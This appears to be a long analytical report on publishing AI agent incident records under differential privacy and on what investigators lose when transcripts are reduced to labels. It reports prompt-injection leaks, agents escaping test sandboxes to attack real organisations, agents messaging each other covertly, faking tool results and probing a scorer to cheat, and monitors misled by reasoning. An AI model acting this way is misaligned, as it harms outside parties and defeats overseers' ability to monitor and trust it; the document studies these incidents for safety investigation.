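They tested the method on a week of journeys by 1.2 million public transport passengers in Montreal, using a tree of twelve levels. They first estimated how many passengers had visited a given set of stations. The average relative error was under 10 percent at ε = 1, and under 12 percent for the shortest queries at ε = 0.5. They also looked for the most common sequences of stations. At ε = 1, the published data included all of the true top 50 and 197 of the true top 250.

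These results are good, but they mostly concern common behaviour. When fewer than 1,210 passengers matched a query, Chen and colleagues divided the error by 1,210 instead of by the true number. An error of 100 passengers therefore counted as about 8 percent even if only three passengers matched. The frequent sequences were also short, typically no more than three stations.

Passengers visited 6.7 stations on average, but the coding agents in Hu and colleagues' study averaged at least thirty steps. A tree of thirty levels would need noise with a standard deviation of about 42, and a branch would need about 85 sessions to pass the cut-off. A shallower tree needs less noise but loses the end of each session, which in the leaked-key example is where the agent sends the key and the user objects. In Montreal, the error fell and then rose as levels were added, with good results between 10 and 16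 levels.

### Short runs of labels

A prefix tree treats "credential read, data sent outside" at steps 4 and 5 as different from the same pair at steps 14 and 15. A 2012 method by Chen, Acs and Castelluccia instead counts short runs of consecutive items, called n-grams, wherever they occur. It uses longer runs only where enough sequences contain them. Combining all positions makes the counts larger, so the noise is smaller relative to them.

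But a list of runs doesn't show which ones came from the same session. If an agent read a poisoned web page twenty steps before it leaked a key, no run of up to five labels would contain both events. Wang and Kankanhalli add that n-grams may not preserve where location traces start and end. Their method uses a short prefix tree for the start of a trace and predicts each later point from the few before it.

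*PrivTree* (Zhang, Xiao and Xie, 2016) builds a tree without fixing its depth in advance. The decision to split a large group reveals very little, since adding or removing one person would hardly ever change it. Only close decisions reveal much, so PrivTree subtracts a penalty that grows with depth from each group's count, which limits how many decisions along any path can be close. The total privacy loss therefore stays bounded however deep the tree grows.

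For maps, where each person is a single point, this removes the link between depth and noise. The benefit is smaller for sequences, because one session affects many counts and the noise still grows with the maximum length. With twelve labels, sessions of up to twenty steps and ε = 1, their formula gives the final counts a standard deviation of about 32. That is slightly more than in the prefix tree, but these counts are larger because they pool every position.

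One of their tests used data much like label sequences. The data covered 80,362 learners on an online course platform, with actions sorted into seven categories, such as watching a video or working on an assignment. The average sequence had 13 actions, and the researchers truncated the 3,653 that were longer than 50. They also used almost a million browsing histories from a news site, with 17 page categories.

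In most tests, PrivTree's precision in finding the most common patterns was more than 10 percent higher than the n-gram method's. It also reproduced the distribution of sequence lengths about as well as the shortened data did without any noise, while the n-gram method had very large errors. Zhang and colleagues caution that publishing anything useful becomes extremely difficult with more than about 1,000 categories, so a short list of possible labels is an advantage.

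In some tests at ε = 0.8 or above, PrivTree reproduced the common patterns more accurately than the shortened data did. Its model captured what usually comes next, so it could fill in some of what the researchers had cut off. This helps someone studying typical behaviour, but it could mislead an investigator, because the usual next step often doesn't happen in an incident.

Even a published proof of privacy may be wrong. Zhang and colleagues considered building their tree with a simpler technique that several earlier papers had used, but they proved that its noise has to grow with the number of questions. Avoiding that growth was the technique's supposed advantage, so the earlier methods that relied on it did not have the privacy guarantee claimed for them.

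### Publishing whole sequences above a threshold

*TraVaS* (Rafiei, Wangelik and van der Aalst, 2022) is more direct. It counts how many people share each complete sequence, or trace variant, adds noise to each count and deletes every variant whose noisy count is at or below a threshold. The threshold is necessary because publishing a rare variant, even with a noisy count, would reveal that somebody had it. The method never invents sequences and doesn't limit their length.

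To see how high the threshold must be, suppose each user contributes one sequence and the publisher adds Laplace noise. A sequence that only one user has starts with a count of 1, so the noise must exceed τ − 1 to lift it above a threshold τ. The probability of this is e^(−ε(τ−1))/2. Setting that equal to δ gives

τ = 1 + ln(1/(2δ))/ε

At ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶, the logarithm is about 13.1, so the threshold is about 14.

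| Users who share the sequence | Chance that the published file includes it |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 5 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 10 | 0.8% |
| 14 | 44% |
| 20 | 99.9% |

TraVaS uses slightly different noise, which takes only whole-number values and has a fixed maximum size. Its formula also gives a threshold of 14 for these settings. Its noise is never below −14, so a variant with 29 or more users always survives.

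The threshold rises quickly under stricter conditions. It is about 132 at ε = 0.1. At ε = 1, it is about 155 if each user may contribute up to ten sequences, because the noise must be ten times larger and each user has up to ten rare sequences that the noise might push over the threshold.

This approach also limits the attack with planted records. Suppose the client who suspects the accounting firm of leaking a credential were to plant 13 matching incidents. At a noisy threshold of about 14, the sequence would appear 16 percent of the time without the firm's record and 44 percent of the time with it. The client would learn something, but couldn't be certain whether the firm's record was included. A smaller ε would bring the two probabilities closer together.

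The loss is greatest when most sequences are rare. By the count in *TraVaS*, the emergency-room log has only 204 more patients than distinct sequences, so at most 14 sequences can be shared by 15 or more patients. Those sequences can cover at most 218 patients. At a threshold of 14, the sequences of nearly four in five patients would therefore probably disappear.

The published tests make the method look more practical than this, partly because they used values of δ between 0.001 and 0.5. At δ = 0.5 and ε = 1, the threshold is only 1, but a guarantee that may fail half the time offers little protection. Most of the reported similarity scores are averages over ten runs. The tests also measured how well a flowchart drawn from each protected log could reproduce the original cases. The fit was almost perfect for a log of 7,554 cases from an IT incident system. For the emergency-room log, it was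 slightly worse than with older methods based on prefix trees, although those methods also add variants that weren't in the original log.

Most whole sequences pass the threshold if nearly everyone follows the same few procedures. Another log has 13,087 loan applications but only 17 variants, so the threshold hardly affects it. Short, routine AI sessions might be similar, but long agent sessions are mostly too distinctive to pass. The leaked-key session is short but so unusual that it would almost certainly be removed too.

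### Why the guarantee rules out a truthful one-off record

A better algorithm can't solve this problem, because it follows from the definition. Let S be every possible output that contains the leaked-key sequence, and suppose that nobody but the programmer has it. If the publishing method never invents sequences, the sequence can't appear without the programmer's session, so Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] = 0. The inequality then becomes

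Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × 0 + δ = δ

The published file contains the real incident with probability at most δ, which is one in a million here. A larger ε doesn't raise this limit, because ε only scales the probability that the incident would appear in the file if it were not in the data, and that probability is zero.

Raising δ to 0.1 instead would defeat the purpose of the guarantee, because the definition would then permit a method that completely exposed one user in ten.

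Another option is a method that sometimes outputs incidents that never happened, as the noisy prefix tree does. Suppose it includes the real incident's sequence half the time. At ε = 1, it would have to include the same sequence at least 18 percent of the time (0.5 divided by 2.7) when no such incident had happened. Finding the sequence in the file would therefore be only weak evidence that the incident was real.

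A sequence is more likely to be published if several victims share it, but the chance grows slowly. Each additional user can multiply the chance by at most e^ε and add at most δ. If an attack produced the same sequence for five users, the best possible truthful method would publish it about once in 11,700 attempts at ε = 1 and δ = 10⁻⁶. At least 14 users would have to share the sequence before it was more likely than not to appear. TraVaS's threshold is therefore close to the minimum that differential privacy allows.

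A company can still publish a one-off incident, for instance with the user's consent, but it can't claim that this guarantee protects the user.

### Synthetic sequences

Some researchers try to avoid thresholds by training a generative model on the real sequences and publishing its output. *TraVaG* (Rafiei, Wangelik and colleagues, 2023) uses a generative adversarial network, in which one neural network produces fake records and another learns to distinguish them from real ones. A third network turns the compressed output of the first into sequences. For each network that both learns directly from private data and affects the output, *TraVaG* limits how much each person's record can change the network during training and adds noise to every update.

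The 2025 follow-up adds a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into records step by step. Both models still produced output at values of δ below 0.001, where TraVaS removed many variants from the IT incident log. But TraVaG's training failed on the emergency-room log at ε = 0.01 for most values of δ. On the loan log with 17 variants, simple noisy counts were clearly more accurate than either model when δ was above 0.0001.

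The privacy claim also has a gap. Both models take their list of possible variants directly from the private data and can produce only variants on that list. *TraVaG* presents this as an advantage, since the output never contains a fake variant, and treats this step as causing no privacy loss. But if only one patient has a certain variant, the model can produce it only because that patient is in the data. By the argument above, the whole procedure can satisfy (ε, δ)-differential privacy only if that variant appears in the output with probability at most δ.

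*Releasing Differentially Private Event Logs Using Generative Models* acknowledges part of the problem. If the model ever produces a variant, anyone who knows that it belongs to a particular person can infer that the person was in the data. The paper describes people as protected against outsiders who lack such detailed knowledge, but differential privacy is supposed to hold whatever the outsider knows. A publisher could fix this by choosing the list of variants without looking at the data or by selecting it privately, though private selection would bring back the threshold.

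A synthetic incident isn't evidence that anything happened, even if the training was private. Suppose one agent reads a web page, then reads a credential to log in to a service. Another agent reads a credential, then sends a backup to the user's own server. A model that predicts each label from the one before could join these into "web page read, credential read, data sent outside". That looks like the leaked-key incident, although neither agent did anything wrong.

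That error wouldn't occur with TraVaG, which uses only real variants, but its frequencies may be wrong. In the follow-up, the diffusion model tended to produce rare variants too often and common ones too seldom when it had little training data. An investigator who counted synthetic credential leaks could wrongly conclude that they were spreading. Synthetic sequences are more useful for testing software that reads incident records, where it doesn't matter whether a particular incident took place.

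### Private summaries of conversations

Differential privacy can also protect written summaries like those in Clio. *Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) produces summaries of chatbot use with a formal privacy guarantee. The system groups similar conversations with a differentially private clustering method. It extracts keywords from each conversation and adds noise to the keyword counts in each group. A language model then writes the group's summary from keywords selected using these noisy counts, without seeing the conversations.

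The last step doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee, because the model works only from information that is already protected. Chen and his co-authors could correct their noisy tree without losing privacy for the same reason. The guarantee therefore doesn't depend on another model detecting that a summary reveals too much, which the automated check failed to do in the attack on Clio. A secret key that occurs in one conversation would almost never survive as a keyword, even if the model received hidden instructions to repeat it.

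The privacy guarantee makes the summaries less detailed. If a group's keywords are "invoice", "upload" and "credential", the model has to infer how they are related. It might report that the users needed help logging in when some were complaining about leaked keys. The developers compared their system with a version modelled on Clio that had no formal guarantee, and found that theirs was more robust in a simple privacy test while still giving meaningful summaries. But these summaries can only suggest subjects to investigate, because they don't correspond to particular conversations.

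### Counts and questions fixed in advance

Differential privacy is much better suited to questions about how often something happens. *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* describes it as especially simple to apply to queries with numerical or categorical answers. Suppose 240 of the 500 users in an incident file had an agent that read a credential and then sent data outside. At ε = 1, the published count would be within 3 of the true count 95 percent of the time. If the number rose to 300 the next month, the increase would be obvious despite the noise.

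The publisher has to add more noise if each user can affect more counts. A table of all twelve labels could count the same user twelve times, which would raise the standard deviation of the noise from 1.4 to about 17. Counting each user only under the label that led to the report would avoid this, but the table would leave out the rest of the session.

Fixing the question in advance also removes the need for a threshold. Suppose a regulator asks every month how many users had the sequence "web page read, credential read, data sent outside". That sequence would appear in the table even if its count were zero, so its presence reveals nothing. The publisher can therefore release every noisy count, with δ = 0.

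This makes small clusters easier to detect. If the attack hit five users, the published number would probably be between 2 and 8. A true count of zero would produce 5 or more only about 0.3 percent of the time, so a published 5 would be reasonable cause for concern. By contrast, a method that published only whole sequences above a threshold would show a sequence shared by five users about once in 18,000 attempts.

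However, the regulator has to know what to ask, and a new kind of attack may not fit any existing question. With twelve labels, the regulator could ask about all 1,728 possible runs of three. If the publisher counted each user under only one run, such as the last three labels before the user objected, the whole table would still have ε = 1. But about six runs that never occurred would show counts of 5 or more by chance, and the regulator would have to work out which high counts were real.

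Doing so takes follow-up questions, and each one uses more of the privacy budget. The regulator could ask whether counts of the same runs were high again the next month, or whether the runs were more common with one product than another. It couldn't ask for the labels of one affected session, because the chance of a truthful answer can't exceed δ, whatever the value of ε.

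## What does an investigator need that labels leave out?

An investigator who gets the exact labels of an affected session, with no noise added, can see what kinds of steps the agent took and in what order. But preventing the next incident usually also requires knowing why the agent took those steps, and most of the evidence for that is in the session's text.

### What can cause an incident

Ezell and colleagues sort the causes of agent incidents into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. System factors come from how developers built the agent, including its training data, training methods, system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) and scaffolding (the code that connects the model to users and tools). Contextual factors come from the particular task, such as an unclear request, a broken tool or a web page with planted instructions. Cognitive errors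 are flaws in how the agent observed, understood, decided or acted. The term covers only flaws visible in an agent's output or behaviour, and doesn't imply that agents think like people.

In one example, a coding assistant adds payments to a website. It might overlook code that already exists, fail to understand that subscriptions need repeat billing, build its own card form when a safer one is available, or leave out error handling. These are different errors, but all four would probably appear as "file changed" under the invented list of twelve labels.

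A single incident can have causes of every kind. In the leaked-key session, a web page contained a hidden instruction (contextual), the scaffolding didn't filter it out (system), and the agent treated it as an order from the user (cognitive).

The framework also links each kind of evidence to the causes it can help test. The first two columns of the table below summarize these links, and the third shows how much of the evidence a label sequence would keep.

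| Evidence | Causes it can help to test | What a label sequence keeps |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | system factors | nothing |
| User's prompts | contextual factors | the type of request |
| Web pages and other outside information | contextual factors | the type of source |
| Scaffolding logs | system factors | nothing |
| Reasoning text | all three | nothing |
| Replies and actions | all three | the type and order of actions |
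| Times, places and identifiers | all three | a rough date and the product |
| System documentation and change logs | system factors | nothing |
| Details of the tools | contextual factors | at most the type of tool |

A company can keep documentation and change logs without keeping anything about the user, because they are separate from the transcript. Sometimes they matter more than the transcript does. In April 2025, an update made OpenAI's GPT-4o flatter its users excessively. One user's transcript would have shown only the flattery, not the combination of training changes that OpenAI suspected had caused it, each of which had looked beneficial.

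Attacks on agents call for more evidence. Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of everything the model could read at each step, because planted text may exist only briefly. They also want a record of every read from and write to the agent's memory. An attacker can plant an instruction in one session that takes effect in another, and a full transcript of the second session might not show where the instruction came from. For the same reason, they ask for the origin and version of any outside data.

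Their list also covers delegation and identity: who started the task, which agents it passed through, and whose permissions the agent used for each tool call. The label "credential read" would be the same whether the agent opened the settings file with the programmer's permissions or with broader ones it should never have had. In the second case, the firm would also need to fix its access controls.

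### Three explanations for the same six labels

An outline of an incident can leave its cause unexplained. In 2025, researchers reported EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that allowed hidden instructions in an email to make the assistant reveal private data. From public information, Ezell and colleagues couldn't tell whether Copilot had mistaken the instructions for the user's or had recognised them as malicious and followed them anyway.

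The running example has the same problem. At least three different stories fit its six labels: code request, file read, web page read, credential read, data sent outside and user objects.

| Cause | What happened | Where the transcript shows it | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden instruction | Invisible text on the help page told AI agents to send the key to a stranger's server | The text of the page, and the agent's reasoning just after reading it | Filter incoming text, block the page and train the agent not to take orders from web pages |
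| Ambiguous request | The programmer wrote "send support whatever they need", so the agent sent the settings file, key included, to the upload service's help desk | The programmer's first message | Make the agent ask before it shares a credential |
| Misreading | The help page gave a made-up address in a sample script, and the agent took it for the real one and sent a test upload there | The sample script, next to the address in the agent's message | Test and train the agent on documentation with placeholders, and check addresses before sending |

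In all three cases, the programmer angrily asks what the agent has just sent. Suppose planted instructions caused six in ten earlier leaks, and each of the three causes is equally likely to produce these labels. The investigator's best estimate of the chance that planted instructions caused this leak is then still six in ten, because the labels haven't changed the odds.

Labels can rule out some explanations. If they show that the agent hadn't read a web page before the leak, hidden text on a web page couldn't have caused it, though hidden text in a file still could.

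A rule that stops agents from sending credentials outside would have prevented the leak in all three stories, despite their different causes, and an investigator could recommend it from the labels alone. But the rule would leave the underlying faults in place. The next hidden instruction might tell an agent to delete the invoices, and an agent that misreads addresses might send a client's tax records to the wrong address.

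The rule might also fail if the agent leaked the key on purpose. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on "model forensics", argues that a bad action doesn't prove bad intent, since a model may have had a benign reason. Intent matters when choosing a remedy because a model that is deliberately subverting its developer would get around a simple text filter.

### What investigators used in 2026

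In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Anthropic then searched its own test records and found that Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations during exercises that were supposed to be simulated (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The published investigations show which parts of the investigators' work depended on text.

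Detection depended least on the details that labels leave out. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, its response began with an alert on 19 July about unusual calls to an identity system. An alert like that needs only the type of event, so labels could support it. Understanding an alert is harder. An earlier one, on 27 June, had led responders to one of the tests, but on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the test. The agents were leaving each other messages in a shared software store, and the leaders responsible for incident response didn't recognise the significance of this.

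Anthropic's incidents might never have come to light without stored transcripts, because the two organisations it had reached hadn't noticed anything. Its first search covered 141,006 test runs. In September, Anthropic reported that this search had missed some transcripts, which contained a fourth incident. It then searched about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. This turned up no further cases as severe. A label sequence contains no addresses to search for. A label such as "outside connection" could have made these connections searchable, but it might not have been on the list of labels, because the tests were supposed to have no internet access.

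Investigators often need exact details to connect records that different people hold. On 20 July, OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored on another company's platform. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after its own break-in, and had found the same storage account in its investigation. These matches showed that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. If both had kept only the label "credential read", they would have had no details to match.

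Labels preserve the outline of a single session, but they don't show how sessions influenced each other. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), carried out with a researcher from Redwood Research, used more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged, and about 1,300 transcripts with the original reasoning. From these, the investigators could work out that roughly 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 of them had joined the attack. They could also identify which agents had given out assignments.

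Finding the cause depended most heavily on text. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that soon after the attack became public, outsiders asked OpenAI about an agent, "How did it rationalize its behavior?" METR concluded from the agents' messages and reasoning that they had attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automated scorer worked.

The Claude models acted in broadly similar ways, but their stated reasons differed. Labels could show that one model stopped, but not why the others continued. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. Claude Mythos 5 briefly suspected it was on the real internet, then convinced itself again that everything was simulated. An internal research model eventually concluded its target was real and stopped.

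### Running the incident again

To test an explanation, investigators can try to reproduce the incident. Anthropic cut off a transcript at a chosen point, edited the text the model would read, and let the model continue many times to see whether it still took the harmful action. This requires the exact words the model had read up to that point.

Anthropic reran Mythos 5 from the moment when it was about to commit to its attack. When Anthropic added signs that the internet was real, the model acknowledged this possibility in 88 percent of reruns, up from about 11 percent. But it went ahead in about 45 percent of reruns with or without those signs. It abandoned its original route every time only when a message stated outright that the server was real, and it still looked for a simulated alternative in 22 percent of those reruns.

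A reminder of which systems were in scope stopped Mythos 5 in 90 percent of reruns when it came right before the model's next step, but in only 40 percent when it came three steps earlier. Opus 4.7 was easier to discourage, and attacked much less often when the text contained clues that nobody had authorised the attack. Clearer information about authorisation might have prevented much of the harm from Opus 4.7, while Mythos 5 would have needed something more forceful.

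In most of the reruns, the research model that had originally stopped by itself carried on attacking, so its decision to stop may have been luck. Even a complete and accurate record of the original run, whether in labels or in text, couldn't have revealed this.

Investigators need the model as well as the transcript to do a rerun. Ezell and colleagues therefore recommend recording the exact model version and settings, which a company could keep alongside a label sequence with little loss of privacy. METR had the transcripts from the Hugging Face attack but no access to the main model behind it, so it couldn't run the same kind of test on that model.

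### Who was responsible, and who else was affected?

Responsibility can depend on the wording of an instruction. Anthropic's prompts told the models that they had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The prompts also set no limits on where the models could look for the hidden information they had to find. Part of the responsibility therefore lies with the people who designed and set up the tests, and a label such as "task received" wouldn't show that.

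Suppose the programmer in the running example had clicked "approve" just before the key left the firm. The label "user approves" would record the click, but not whether the agent had explained what it was about to send. Pustozerova and colleagues want records to distinguish the freedom an agent had by design from the freedom it exercised. In this case, that distinction depends on what the approval message said.

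Labels are more useful for estimating how far a problem has spread. The developer can quickly count the sessions in which an agent read a web page, then read a credential, and then sent data outside. The count would include harmless sessions, such as backups to a user's own server, and would miss agents that read the same poisoned page but did something else. With the page's address, the developer could find every agent that had opened it. The developer would also need to know who the other victims were to warn them, and a record without a user number is designed to prevent that.

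### Labels that nobody can correct

Investigators often change their minds, but they can do so only while they still have the evidence. In July, Anthropic considered its incidents closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models' alignment (how well their behaviour matches what their developers intend). It thought so partly because Claude kept describing the real internet as a simulation. In September, it withdrew that judgement and called the models' behaviour reckless and their reasoning biased.

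Some of the new evidence came from the results of Mythos 5's tool calls. When Anthropic showed these results one at a time to separate copies of the model, the copies judged that 79 percent came from real systems. During the incident, the model's reasoning had clearly acknowledged that the systems were real for only about 1 percent of its actions. If Anthropic had recorded the July verdict as the label "operational failure" and deleted the transcripts, nobody could have run this test, and the wrong label would have stayed on file.

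METR corrected a smaller mistake. Its investigators first thought that "PHASEONE", a word that kept appearing in the agents' messages, meant a stage of a project. They learned only on their third visit to OpenAI that it was the name of an agent, usually one coordinating much of the others' work. A label based on the first reading would have hidden that agent's role.

A model that assigns labels can make the same mistake as the agent it is labelling. Anthropic tested new monitors that read a model's reasoning and found that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led them to classify the environment as simulated. The labelling model that Hu and colleagues used for coding agents also reads the agent's reasoning, so a model like this might label a real break-in as simulated, and nothing in the record would show the error.

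A failure that nobody foresaw has no label. Someone writing labels for OpenAI's tests before 2026 might have included "package requested" and "file written", but probably not "message left for another agent". The agents' messages would then have looked like routine use of the software store. An "other" label would help only if somebody noticed that a step didn't fit the existing labels, and these steps would have seemed to fit.

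OpenAI still had the text of earlier training runs, so it could go back and look for behaviour it hadn't known to look for at the time. It found that agents had occasionally communicated through improvised channels. In one run, the overall rate of unauthorised communication stayed roughly constant, but more serious cases, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, rose sharply. If OpenAI had kept only labels from a fixed list, it could have started counting this behaviour only after adding a category for it.

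### Transcripts can mislead too

An agent's reasoning text isn't a reliable account of what caused its actions. Ezell and colleagues warn that the stated reasons may differ from the process that produced the behaviour, and Anthropic admitted that its July report had relied too heavily on what Claude said it believed. Questioning the model afterwards doesn't settle what caused its actions either. When Anthropic paused the Mythos 5 transcript and asked whether the model's actions might be causing real harm, it acknowledged the possibility 13 percent of the time, compared with 27 percent when the question came as a private note that operators wouldn't read.

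Agents can also falsify the record. METR found that about 7 percent of the transcripts it examined contained faked tool results. The cases it found were small tests, but it couldn't rule out having missed more sophisticated ones. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see, so the two reports may be describing different logs. Labels based on a falsified transcript would be wrong too. But a label from a separate network monitor wouldn't depend on the transcript, so a label like "data sent outside" could show that a transcript with no record of data leaving was false.

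Investigators may disagree about motives even when they have plenty of text. METR thinks the agents were mostly trying to understand the scorer rather than steal answers, while OpenAI describes them as trying to find or steal solutions. The two explanations overlap, since both involve cheating on the test, but a company that believed only the second might protect its answer files and leave the scorer exposed.

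Nobody can read a thousand very long transcripts in a few days. METR used about $400,000 worth of AI processing over six days and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable. Those agents sorted messages into categories, and Anthropic similarly used models to classify Claude's reasoning and answers. Large investigations therefore also use labels. But unlike someone who has only the labels, these investigators could read the text behind a surprising result, or change the categories and start again.

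Raw logs can also be too detailed to interpret. Pustozerova and colleagues give the example of a log that records a click on a region of a web page, when the investigator needs to know that the user clicked "approve". A good label records what the click meant while the information needed to work that out is still available.

Labels are most valuable for comparing incidents across companies. Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026), in *Scheming in the wild*, searched 183,420 transcripts that people had shared on the social network X for signs of AI systems covertly pursuing goals that their users or developers didn't intend. They scored each report out of nine and counted 698 separate incidents from October 2025 to March 2026 that scored at least five. The monthly number rose 4.9-fold over that period, while posts discussing such behaviour rose only 1.7-fold. No single company's records could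 have provided that count. But they started from transcripts, and scored them afterwards, because transcripts show what the systems actually did.

Categories that are too coarse can make different incidents look the same. Ezell and colleagues cite two accidents involving the same self-driving vehicle, with similar injuries. One involved unexpected braking, the other a misidentified stop sign. A database could record both as collisions with the same type of harm and the same technical cause. It would count the accidents correctly, but an engineer trying to prevent a third couldn't tell from the records whether to work on braking or sign recognition.

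## How much worse is diagnosis from partial records in experiments?

Several research groups have measured how much missing information impairs diagnosis by showing an analyst the same runs with different parts of the record removed. Coarse records are often good enough to raise an alarm, but they are much worse for finding the step that caused a failure or for explaining it.

No study appears to have given human investigators only label sequences from real users' sessions. In most of these experiments, a language model analyzes records of benchmark tasks. Researchers planted many of the faults so that they would know the right answer. Some of the reduced records keep file names or snippets of text that a label sequence would omit.

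### Raising an alarm

In *TelemetrySuffBench*, Zhu and Pu (2026) generated 312 agent runs and planted a fault in 216 of them. In each run, the agent has to update one particular record, such as a support ticket, and a final check tests whether it updated the right one. In the faulty runs, one component picks a reference to the wrong record. Nothing looks wrong until later steps follow that reference and update the wrong record.

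Five language models then had to decide whether each run was faulty and, if so, at which step the fault began. They saw the same runs in six versions, four of which appear in the table. The detection score is F1, which falls with both missed faults and false alarms. The ranges cover the five models.

| What the models could see | Detection (F1) | Step where the fault began |
|---|---|---|
| Everything | 99.3–100% | 33.8–97.2% |
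| Type, order and status of steps, links between them, tool names and arguments | 99.5–100% | at most 0.5% |
| All steps, with their contents blacked out | 78.9–100% | at most 0.5% |
| Type, order and status of steps, and links between them | 82.7–100% | 0% |

The last row is the closest to a label sequence, and its detection scores are high. But every version kept the status of the final check, so a model could detect a failure from that status alone. The leaked-key session might contain no failed step, because the agent read the settings file and sent the message without error. The user's objection would then be the only sign of trouble in its labels.

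Attacks that cause no errors are harder to detect from coarse data. In *Content-Aware Attack Detection in LLM Agent Tool-Call Traffic*, Zavrak (2026) trained programs to tell attacked sessions from normal ones in a public dataset of 4,402. One version used the name of each tool, a scrambled code for its arguments and the length of the response. Another used numerical summaries of what the arguments and responses meant. The scores are AUC values, so guessing gives 0.5.

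The same kind of program scored 0.64 with metadata and 0.92 with content, and the best program with content reached 0.975. Attacks in this dataset mostly changed the data passing through the tools rather than which tools the agent called, so a list of tool names gave little evidence of an attack.

The gap might be smaller on other data. All the attacked sessions came from one model and the normal ones from eight, so the programs that read the content may have partly learned to recognise that model's style. On a second dataset, with shorter sessions and subtler attacks, the best score with content was only 0.78.

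Zavrak's metadata score also rose from 0.64 to 0.90 when the training and test sessions shared the same tasks. The program had apparently learned to associate tools with particular tasks, and this helped only on tasks it had already seen. This is a problem for incident records, because tool names could reveal what a user was working on without showing that somebody had attacked the session.

The result most favourable to coarse labels comes from Dhodapkar and Pishori's *SAFETYDRIFT* (2026). They ran an agent on 40 simulated office and technical tasks, for a total of 357 runs and 2,947 steps. At each step, they recorded the most sensitive data the agent had seen so far, the most powerful kind of tool it had used, and whether its actions could be undone. They then used fixed rules to convert these records into five risk levels, from "safe" to "violated". For example, an agent that had read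 credentials and then made an irreversible network request was rated "violated".

Their monitor treats these levels as a Markov chain, in which the next level depends only on the current one. They counted how often each level followed each other level in 285 runs to get a table of probabilities, P. Raising P to the power h (Pʰ) gives the chance of reaching a violation within h steps. The monitor uses a separate table for each kind of task and raises an alarm when that chance passes a threshold.

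On 72 other runs, the monitor caught 94.7 percent of violations, an average of 3.7 steps in advance, and raised false alarms on 11.8 percent of safe runs. A language model that judged each step separately caught 52.6 percent of violations and raised false alarms on 38.2 percent of safe runs.

These figures are weaker evidence of real harm than they seem, because Dhodapkar and Pishori defined a violation using the same coarse labels. The labels don't record whether an agent removed the private details before it sent an email, so some "violations" may have been harmless. The monitor predicts later labels from earlier ones, and nobody checked those labels against actual leaks.

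The kind of task also predicts violations very well by itself. All 100 runs of research and communication tasks ended in a violation, as did 80 of the 100 data-handling runs, but only 6 of the 157 runs of system administration and debugging did. A rule that flagged every research, communication and data-handling run would have caught 97 percent of all violations, with false alarms on 12 percent of safe runs. That is about as good as the monitor, although the monitor's alarms also indicate when the danger arises.

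An alarm can come from data outside the transcript. The system in *AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) monitors an agent from the operating system and records the commands it runs, the files it opens and the servers it contacts. In 50 test runs, simple rules detected 14 of the 18 attacks that the agent carried out and raised no alarms in the 32 runs where it carried out no attack. The rules need exact file paths and server addresses, which a label sequence doesn't keep. A company could still apply such rules while the details exist and store only the resulting alert.

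### Finding the step where things went wrong

Zhu and Pu's models almost never found the origin of a fault when its text was removed. When the models saw tool names and arguments but no results, 98 percent of their answers pointed to the step that changed the wrong ticket instead of the earlier step that selected it. An analyst who made the same mistake with the leaked-key session would blame the step that sent the key and overlook the web page that caused the leak.

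The zero in the last row of the table is partly a result of the experiment's design. The faulty runs came in pairs that differed only in where the fault began, and the two runs in a pair looked identical without the text of the faulty decision. The experiment therefore shows that a record of steps can lose all evidence of a fault's origin, but not that it usually does.

*RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports a less extreme result from 6,257 runs with planted errors. The best program that relied on the structure of a run found the decisive step 46 percent of the time, compared with 88.5 percent for the paper's own program, which read the text. The structural score is probably well above chance, since the runs averaged about six records. Order and position can evidently help locate an error when runs are short.

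Failures that nobody planted are much harder to trace. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected 220 failed runs from three agent systems that were answering research questions or fixing software. For each run, experts marked the step at which failure became inevitable and the component responsible, such as a planner or a web browser agent. If a later component should have caught an earlier one's mistake but didn't, they blamed the later one.

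A language model then tried to reach the same verdicts from records that varied in completeness. "System information" in the table means the task, the agents' prompts and tools, and the system's design. "Inputs" means everything a component could read before it acted.

| Record | Right component | Right step |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 66% | 30% |
| Without system information | 57% | 23% |
| Without inputs | 56% | 19% |
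| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |

Chen and colleagues report that complete records improved accuracy by 76 percent in relative terms, from 17 to 30 percent. The model still picked the wrong step in most runs. Letting it rerun parts of the failed session raised accuracy to 33 percent. The model was also given the correct answer to each task, which an investigator often doesn't have. Without that answer, accuracy with the complete record fell to 26 percent.

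Even the "outputs only" record contains the full text of everything the components wrote, far more than a label sequence. Zhu and Pu tested a version closer to labels, with the contents hidden, on 218 of the same runs. Their five models found the decisive step in 10 to 24 percent of runs with the text, but without it they never found the step or named the right component. Guessing would have produced a few correct components, so the models probably often gave no answer, which counted as an error.

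Diagnosis is hard even from complete transcripts. *TRAJDEBUG* (Qi, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on seven sets of failed runs, and the best one found the critical step 34 percent of the time on average. On coding runs averaging 120 steps, it succeeded 24 percent of the time. People did better, but they also disagreed more about long runs. At least two of three annotators chose the same step in 98 percent of customer-service and similar runs and 92 percent of the coding runs.

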